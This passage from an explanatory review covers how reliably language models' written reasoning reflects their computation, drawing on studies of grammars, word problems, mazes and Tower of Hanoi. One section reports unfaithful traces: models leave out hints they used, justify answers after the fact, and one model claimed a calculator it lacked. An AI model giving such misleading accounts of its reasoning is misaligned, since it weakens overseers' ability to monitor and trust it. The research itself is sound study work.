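Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the size of the grammar and the length of the string. Some models were highly accurate on the smallest grammars, but accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of two-symbol rules. As that number approached 500, every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also dropped sharply as strings grew from about 5 to 15 symbols. Some models favoured one answer. GPT-4.1 nano and mini accepted nearly every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length.

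In its reasoning trace for one five-symbol string, GPT-4.1 mini tried each place to divide the string, followed the rules and found a full derivation. On harder problems, models often argued from surface features instead, such as the length of the string or the number of ways to produce one of its symbols. The distilled DeepSeek model happened to be right when it rejected one string, but its reason was that the string lacked t27, a symbol that didn't occur anywhere in the grammar.

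To measure the change, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the traces of the three GPT-4.1 models. A trace counted as rule-based only if it gave a full derivation or a rigorous argument that none existed. The share of rule-based traces peaked on short strings, then fell quickly as strings got longer and the models turned to guessing. GPT-5 agreed with human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 responses. But it didn't check every step, so some traces it labeled rule-based probably contained errors.

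Trace length followed a similar pattern. It peaked at about a tenth of the limit on strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols, then declined, even though the correct method takes more work on longer strings. OpenAI didn't reveal the traces of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing.

The inference is plausible but indirect, because a short trace can be valid when a string is easy to rule out. In the five-rule grammar, for example, any string that doesn't end in y can be rejected without further checking. But the models' accuracy fell, which suggests that they mostly weren't finding such arguments.

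The results on the largest problems say less about rule use than they seem to. No model could have written out millions of checks, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that written steps are enough for such problems assumes that the model may write as many as it needs. The decline on shorter strings is more informative. A string of ten symbols has only 165 possible cuts, and the models had plenty of tokens left. They could describe a sound method and carry it out on small cases, so the failure lay mostly in keeping to it as the work grew. (Puzzles with long sequences of moves test more directly how errors accumulate.)

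The benchmark may also be easier than it could be, because the strings that didn't belong to a grammar were random. For stronger models, Petty and colleagues recommend near misses, made by slightly changing a valid string. The scores come from models several generations older than those of 2026, so they can't show where the decline begins for current models.

### Rules that nobody states

When a model has to discover the rule, written reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models short records of games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack and asked what the rules were. Each game mixed normal rules with invented ones. A chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and a poker hand of five consecutive primes could beat three of a kind.

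Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On the invented ones, the four reasoning models usually did worse than the four without built-in reasoning. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the paired models differ in other ways. The test used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged whether each proposed rule, including its own, matched the real one.

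Two people read the failed traces and sorted the errors. About 80% or more arose when the model wrongly answered one of its own intermediate questions. The most common mistake, in 40% to 61% of failures, was to apply arithmetic to things that aren't quantities, such as card suits. In other traces, the model generalized from too few examples or invented a rule that the record didn't support. Less often, it asked an unhelpful question, or stopped too early or too late.

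Jin and colleagues explain the damage with a formula for how an error changes from one step to the next:

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε.

Here eₖ is the distance between the model's guess and the true rule after step k, α measures how well the step's question bears on that rule, γ is the weight the model gives to the result, and ε is random error in the result. With γ = 0.5 and a well-chosen question (α = 1), a step halves the error. With a misleading question (α = −0.5), the error grows by a quarter, and further steps of the same kind make it worse.

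They also derive an ideal trace length, after which more steps do harm. That result needs further assumptions. If γ is constant and the other quantities vary independently from step to step, every step multiplies the expected squared error by the same factor and adds the same amount, so the error moves in only one direction.

Finally, Jin and colleagues tried to guide the reasoning without retraining the models. They supplied a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them against further cases, added worked examples that avoided needless arithmetic, and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. These measures raised accuracy on several invented chess and dice rules by 20% to 40%, and in most games the guided reasoning models outperformed the models without reasoning. Much of the loss therefore came from how the models used written reasoning, rather than from written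 reasoning itself. But the researchers had designed the guidance around errors from the same four games, so it may help less with other kinds of hidden rule.

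## Correct answers with invalid written reasoning

GPT-4 sometimes decoded several letters of a cipher wrongly and still wrote the right word. Such mismatches are easy to find in ciphers because each coded letter has one correct value. They are much harder to find in a reasoning model's trace, which may run to dozens of pages of ordinary language. Many sentences have several reasonable readings, and nobody has set a standard for what each step must contain. Checking a trace therefore requires a patient human reader or a second language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

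The steps often go unchecked in training too. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, for correct answers in the right format, so an invalid trace that ended in the right answer received the same reward as a valid one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often right answers come with invalid traces, using word problems written by a program. The program has a record of which quantities each solution needs, so it can check a trace step by step.

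### The manatee problem

The program, iGSM, comes from Tian Ye and co-authors, who had used it to argue that small transformers learn to reason and plan. One of its problems gives four facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
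- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The program also stores a dependency graph, which records the quantities needed to compute each other quantity. For this question, the graph and the arithmetic are as follows:

| Quantity | Depends on | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea per manatee | nothing | 18 |
| A, manatees per marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
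| Q, salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m, organs per manatee | Q and w | 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16 |
| z, organs per marsh | A and m | 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

The last two quantities don't appear in the problem. A solver has to infer that a manatee's organs are its ilea and salivary glands, and that the marsh contains that many organs for each manatee. The solver also has to leave out the walruses. Each row is one operation, so this problem has five.

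In a valid trace, every step uses exactly the quantities given for it in the graph, all of them already defined in the trace, and gets the arithmetic right. The last step defines the quantity in the question. Suppose a trace computes m as A + w instead of Q + w. Because A and Q are both 21, the result is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. But the step adds manatees to ilea, so the trace is invalid. The checker doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so it also passes a few traces that end in wrong answers.

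### Right answers after wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, each with a valid trace that contained no unnecessary steps. They trained other models on damaged traces, on traces from other problems, or on answers alone. The table gives the share of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes every later product zero.

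| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% of sentences shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

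The model trained on valid traces almost always wrote valid traces for problems like those in its training. On longer problems, more and more of its correct answers followed invalid ones:

| Operations | Correct answers, of 4,096 | With an invalid trace | Invalid traces that pass every syntactic and arithmetic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
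| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

The last column counts invalid traces whose errors show up only when the trace is compared with the problem. A reader who checked only that the trace was well formed and the sums were right would have accepted 384 of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. Most of the other 366 contained a formula that the checker couldn't parse, for instance because it used a symbol the trace never defined. None failed on arithmetic. For a model of this kind, fluent text and correct sums are poor evidence that a trace solves the given problem.

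The 31.6% is a poor estimate for other settings because errors in this arithmetic often still lead to the correct answer. At 23 operations, 377 traces failed because a step read the wrong quantity. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity or its result happened to have the right value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such coincidences are more frequent than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros.

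Puduppully and colleagues' models were also weaker than the originals. Ye and co-authors reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations had both a correct answer and a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe and reached 39.7%. Answer accuracy was ten percentage points lower in a second run. The proportion of correct answers that had valid traces varied less. It was 68% in both runs and 71% after twice as much training.

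Where a checker could measure validity, it still helped predict whether the answer was correct. At 23 operations, the model was right after 94% of its valid traces and 32% of its invalid ones. A human reader can't tell whether a trace is valid just from its tidy appearance and correct answer.

### What the trace contributes

The model trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It solved 82% of in-distribution problems, but almost half of those had four operations or fewer, and it solved nearly all of these. Its accuracy fell to 30% at 11 operations and 20% at 15. Beyond the training range, it did little better than a model that always answered 0.

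The borrowed traces apparently did not help, since the model trained without traces did at least as well at every length. Both models probably solved only what a single forward pass can compute.

The shuffled traces, by contrast, contained words and numbers from the right problem. Puduppully and colleagues randomly shuffled the tokens in the first sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. In the mildest version, they shuffled the first tenth of the sentences, rounded up to a whole number, which came to 21% of the tokens. The model trained on these traces learned to begin with jumbled text of its own, so all its traces were invalid, but it answered as accurately as the model trained on valid traces.

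This result is weaker evidence against the importance of content than it may seem. The first sentences of a trace tend to define the simplest quantities, which a model may not need to write out. A jumble can also carry information. In one trace by a model trained with 30% of sentences shuffled, later steps took the correct values 13 and 22 from the jumble.

Shuffling more of the trace lowered accuracy much more, especially on longer problems. With 30% of sentences shuffled, accuracy fell by less than two points on in-distribution problems but by 40 points on problems with 20 operations. With 50% shuffled, the model did no better on the 20-operation problems than the one that wrote no trace. A trace can therefore be useful without being valid, but the model depends more on the trace's content as problems get longer.

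Ye and co-authors also took their model's omission of irrelevant facts, such as the walruses, as evidence of planning, but the training traces had left them out too. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

Puduppully and colleagues also kept the text of a problem and changed the question, for example to the number of salivary glands per manatee. The original model sometimes computed quantities that only the old question required. On problems with 20 operations, unneeded steps appeared in 3.7% of the correctly answered traces, and in 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. The model therefore adapted more than 90% of these traces to the new question, so the researchers go too far in concluding that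 the short traces reflected how the questions were posed and not a planning ability.

### Search traces in mazes

Traces from the wrong problem helped a great deal in mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Subbarao Kambhampati, who argues that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", co-authored both this study and the one on word problems.

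The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the open cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell four steps from the start, three columns and two rows from the goal, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. The trace lists every cell that the search opens or closes, with its g and h. A program can replay these operations and reject the trace if one of them enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't open, or breaks another rule.

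Valmeekam and colleagues trained one pair of models on mazes without loops and another pair on cave-like mazes with open spaces. In each pair, one model learned from correct traces and the other from traces taken from different mazes. They then trained all four models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The table gives results on the kind of maze each model was trained on, with validity measured only on mazes that the model solved.

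| Mazes | Training traces | Solved before | Solved after | Valid before | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

A model trained without traces solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes. Training on irrelevant traces raised that to 83%, so in this task the benefit can't have come from following the search. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers whether or not the traces were valid, then made all four models more accurate without making their traces reliably more valid. The share of valid traces fell by almost half in the cave-like mazes and stayed near 98% in the others.

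Nobody has established why irrelevant traces help here and not in word problems. The extra tokens may give a transformer more room for parallel calculations. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models trained to write meaningless filler did nearly as well as with real steps on a task that splits into parallel parts, but not on tasks where each step depends on the previous one. Wei and colleagues tested rows of dots on models without such training. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like a helpful addition to the prompt, which needn't mean anything to a person. They also found that mixing a few swapped traces into correct ones lowered accuracy, while swapping nearly all of them restored it, so consistency seems to matter.

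Their standard for validity is strict, because one invalid operation makes the whole trace invalid. In a separate test of longer searches, a model trained on correct traces solved 16% of the hardest mazes, and 52% of those solutions had valid traces. A* needs 4,000 to 4,500 tokens for such a maze, or at least 800 operations of five tokens each. If the model's traces were about that long and its errors independent, an error rate below one in a thousand operations would make half of the traces invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues say the model learned the style of the algorithm and not its mechanism, but the results are also consistent with a model that follows the algorithm closely, with occasional errors.

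Trace length was also a poor sign of difficulty. The model trained on mazes without loops wrote longer traces when A* needed more operations, provided the mazes were like those in training. On cave-like mazes, this relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Whether a trace reports the computation

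The experiments with word problems and mazes did not measure whether traces are faithful. This matters to developers who read traces to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors developed a test of faithfulness that added something to the prompt to push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the addition. The reasoning could be plausible and still leave it out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, using hints about the answer, some correct and some deliberately wrong. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

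*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews this research and reports that reinforcement learning on outcomes made the models acknowledge hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. A trace that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but its other steps may still have influenced the answer. The models could answer these questions without much written work, so the results may not carry over to problems that require it.

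Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair made the same comparison with the two items swapped, so one answer had to be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. It often also denied that the salt flat lies south of the river, arguing that the comparison makes no sense across continents. It answered no to the first question in 99% of 200 attempts and to the reversed question in 63%.

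The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Arcuschin and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that models often settle on an answer and then justify it. They could partly predict a model's bias toward one answer from its internal state before it began to write. But they acknowledge that rewording a question may instead lead the model to recall different facts and actually reason from them. Low rates of the pattern are also hard to interpret, because a model that knows the geography will answer both questions correctly whether or not its written reasoning is faithful.

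In a second experiment, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached a correct answer through an illogical step and presented it as proved. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it identified the flaw.

Analysis of a model's internal features can give more direct evidence. Anthropic compared two calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, so the written step matched a real computation. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one.

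The researchers then gave the model a hint. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the prompt said that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although it is about 0.755. Its features showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to find the value it needed. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's written reasoning reached that one instead. Wrong suggestions didn't change the result for the square root. Unlike the model's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59, which came after the answer, the invented cosine came before the answer and helped to produce it, even though the model hadn't actually calculated the cosine.

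Analyzing a model's internals is slow, so researchers often alter its written reasoning instead. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the model had probably settled on it before writing the last eight. Those eight sentences might still describe the computation accurately, and an answer that depends on every sentence could come from a process that the sentences don't describe.

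*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning when the problem requires more computation and when the model has been trained to reason. Larger models without such training often answer without relying on what they write. Similarly, in *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the study used only one kind of hint.

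### When traces help

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested when writing out a proof makes a model more accurate. They generated 23 million true and false statements of propositional logic and a proof for each in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, some to write the proof and then "true" or "false", and others to answer immediately. They trained each model on the half of the statements with shorter proofs and tested it on statements with longer ones.

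The statements fell into four sets that differed in breadth (the number of distinct statements of a given size) and depth (the number of steps in a proof). One broad set allowed any logical formula, and another allowed only formulas built from "if … then". In a narrow set, the problem was whether one statement occurred in a list of alternatives. The deepest set, also narrow, used the pigeonhole principle, for example that four pigeons can't occupy three holes without sharing. Each pigeon could use only certain holes, which makes the proofs much longer.

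Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad sets, while models that answered immediately did better on the narrow ones. On the pigeonhole problems, the gap reached 50 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model. The proof-writing models generally gave fewer wrong answers, but they often never finished, which accounted for a large part of the loss. The models that answered immediately may not have used a sound method either, because shortcuts are more likely to work on a narrow set.

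Tong and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simpler task that they could analyse mathematically. Given B separate chains of D symbols, such as s₁ → s₂ → s₃, a model must judge whether one symbol leads to another. They trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of symbols a short distance apart and tested it on pairs further apart. When it answered directly, its accuracy on the test pairs fell in proportion to 1/B² as the number of chains grew, apparently because it had learned associations specific to the training pairs. When it listed the symbols of a chain first, its accuracy stayed flat.

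Long chains reversed the advantage. The longest chain that a network of width H could learn grew in proportion to H with direct answers, but only to √H with traces. Doubling the width therefore doubled the learnable length with direct answers but raised it by only about 41% with traces. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the authors' summary for the Kempner Institute, explains that long traces "dilute the information needed to reach the right answer". In the logic problems, however, proofs that never ended seem to have been the larger problem.

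Differences between the problems may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the manatee experiments, in which traces mattered more as problems got longer. The manatee problems had at most 23 operations and came in trillions of forms, so the model could write out the whole solution and had little chance of finding a shortcut. Pigeonhole proofs can grow exponentially and have little variety. Written steps seem to help most when a problem needs more computation than one pass allows but the full solution is still short enough to write reliably. Tong and colleagues' models copied fixed proofs, so the results may differ for reasoning models, which can develop their own traces through reinforcement learning.

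### Recovering from inserted errors

Reasoning models can also correct errors as they go. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open models partway through traces that had led to correct answers. They altered the text in seven ways, for instance by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue from there eight times.

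In most settings, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. After a passage about American slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. Recovering from the Wikipedia text made traces 53% to 167% longer in seven of the models and more than 600% longer in the other two.

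The written corrections suggest that the models detected many of the errors, but a model can also recover by not depending on the damaged text, as in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment with equations. When von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's trace, recovery depended almost entirely on which model finished. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's traces. The smallest model recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, barely more than the 65% with its own. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, so a strong model could perhaps have solved the problem again without using the earlier steps.

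Paraphrasing the trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it introduced no error. The researchers had another model paraphrase the trace up to the interruption and checked a sample to confirm that the meaning was the same. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". Doubtful sentences normally made up about 15% of a trace, but after a paraphrase the models' own continuations contained only half as many. Most models also stopped sooner. Adding the word "Wait" after an interruption improved recovery, by as much as 20 points when the inserted text was the start of an unrelated trace. These phrases add nothing to a derivation, and a validity checker would ignore them, but they seem to make a model more likely to check its work.

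## Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and long sequences of moves

A model that makes a mistake partway through a trace can still recover if the final answer is one short number. It has less room for error when the answer is a list of hundreds of moves, because a single illegal move makes the whole list wrong. "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, used puzzles of this kind, and the debate that followed centred on two of them, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

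### The two puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and no disk may go on top of a smaller one.

The largest disk can reach the third peg only when all the others are on the second. The solver therefore moves the other n − 1 disks to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The minimum number of moves is M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

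Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but choosing the next move doesn't get harder. With an even number of disks, a solver can alternate between two moves. The first moves the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first. The second is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N talent agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people and can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat that holds two, two pairs need five crossings. Agent 2 takes actor 2 across and comes back, both agents cross, agent 1 comes back, and agent 1 takes actor 1 across. Three pairs need 11 crossings, and the solver has to search for an order that works.

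### Accuracy that falls to zero

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested models on these two puzzles and two others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap sides on a one-row board by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves with N checkers of each colour. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers chose puzzles because they could change the size without changing the rules, and because a simulator could check every move. A solution had to use only legal moves and end in the right position, but it didn't have to be the shortest.

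The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. With thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed with about eight or more. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs.

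The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but the traces got shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. In Claude's traces for easy puzzles, the right solution often appeared early and wrong ones followed. For medium-sized puzzles, the right solution tended to appear late, and for the largest it never appeared.

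Shojaee and colleagues then changed the prompt to include pseudocode for a complete solution. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They also recorded the first wrong move in each solution. With ten disks, Claude often made about 100 correct moves before its first error. With twelve, it sometimes failed before move 50, and in River Crossing it failed at around move 4.

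### Objections and replies

Some solutions are too long to write out. Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a Hanoi move takes ten tokens. Twelve disks then need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, which is more than the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version of the study. But they replied that the collapse starts at seven or eight disks, whose solutions take only about 1,300 and 2,600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate.

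Lawsen also suggested that models choose to stop early, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This can explain incomplete lists but not wrong moves near the beginning. With eight disks, the first error typically came between moves 40 and 50 of 255. In comments quoted by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended the shorter traces as good judgment by models that faced thousands of error-prone steps. That is plausible for twelve disks but less so for eight.

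Random sampling of tokens might also have caused the failures. Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token instead. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with ordinary sampling it had solved 18% of them and failed completely only at nine disks. Random sampling therefore wasn't the main cause, although errors can still build up in a network without randomness.

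The River Crossing results had a more serious flaw. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study included such cases and counted them as failures. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their finding still holds because the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

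Lawsen also asked the models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, instead of the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable figures. The models could apparently state the method, but such programs are common online, and writing one doesn't require carrying out 32,767 moves. For this reason, Shojaee and colleagues had excluded code from their tests. Chan objected that people use models with code interpreters, so the limits of a model on its own matter less. His point concerns what AI systems can accomplish, while the Apple experiment tested whether a model can carry out a procedure itself.

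Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke. Claude Opus had written most of it, and the first version contained mistakes, including a wrong token count. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that readers had taken for serious research. The comment's criticism of River Crossing is still correct, and other researchers confirmed it.

A different objection to the pseudocode test is that models have probably seen the Hanoi algorithm many times in training, so including it in the prompt may give them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. But the pseudocode for that puzzle describes a backtracking search, which tries moves, undoes those that lead to dead ends, and can take far more steps than the solution has moves. The Hanoi result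 is therefore better evidence that the models had trouble following a known method.

### The Spanish replication

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two disputed experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They split each Hanoi puzzle into stages to get around the output limit. At each stage the model wrote a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten.

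The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

The stages also made the task harder in one respect. The researchers used the original prompts with small changes, so the model apparently had no method to follow. It had to work out what to do next from a position in the middle of the puzzle, which takes more planning than continuing a list it has already begun. These failures may therefore reflect poor planning as well as poor execution.

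For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution. Any number of pairs can cross in a boat that holds four or more people, but at most three pairs can cross in a boat for two, and at most five in a boat for three. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, although the models in the Apple study had failed with three pairs.

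The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because the solution repeats one simple pattern. The boat holds four, so two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring it back, and nobody is separated from their own agent. Repeating this 98 times before a last crossing brings everyone over in 197 moves. The hardest puzzle for the model had five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and no simple pattern repeats. Success on the large puzzle shows that a model from 2025 could write about 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple enough. Hanoi also has a simple pattern, but each move depends on where the disks are.

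### Small errors that add up

By the product rule, a model that makes one error per 1,000 moves solves the ten-disk puzzle with a probability of 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. With twenty disks, the probability is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. To have an even chance with twenty disks, the model could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

However, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Apple results well. At a constant rate, a model that solves five disks 95% of the time would solve eight disks 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over that range, so its errors per move must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew.

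*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) explains how this could happen. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. The paper assumes that the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, which causes small deviations. Because the tokens in such a task resemble one another, these deviations tend to push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the length of the task. When the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

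They also assume that the largest deviation in an answer has q independent components, each following a normal distribution. The probability that the whole answer is correct is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where c is the length of the task, r measures the noise relative to the threshold, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The number q stands for the number of ways in which the model might plausibly go wrong. When q = 2, the formula reduces to

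a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this formula with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy stays high at first and then drops steeply, which can look like a sudden collapse on a graph even though the noise has grown steadily.

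Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of Hanoi, the models had to write the first c moves for ten disks, which were labeled randomly so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. The prompt also told the models which disk to move. At move n, it is the kth-smallest disk, where k is the position of the last 1 in the binary form of n, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

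Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, following the predicted curve. The formula also fitted most of the other tasks well. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified one method, the formula fitted the addition results too.

The good fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause. Raju and Netrapalli chose r and q separately for each model and task, and they didn't measure errors in attention. If the deviations grew with the square root of the length, the formula would fit about equally well with larger values of q. The researchers tested the mechanism itself on multiplication by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit with its place, written as a power of x, so that attention could find the right digit more easily. Flash then did better than the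 stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. But the labels also changed the method of multiplication, so better attention may not explain the whole gain.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that noise, rather than a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse. Even so, a model whose accuracy depends on the length of the list of moves isn't carrying out the rule reliably.

### Losing track of the position

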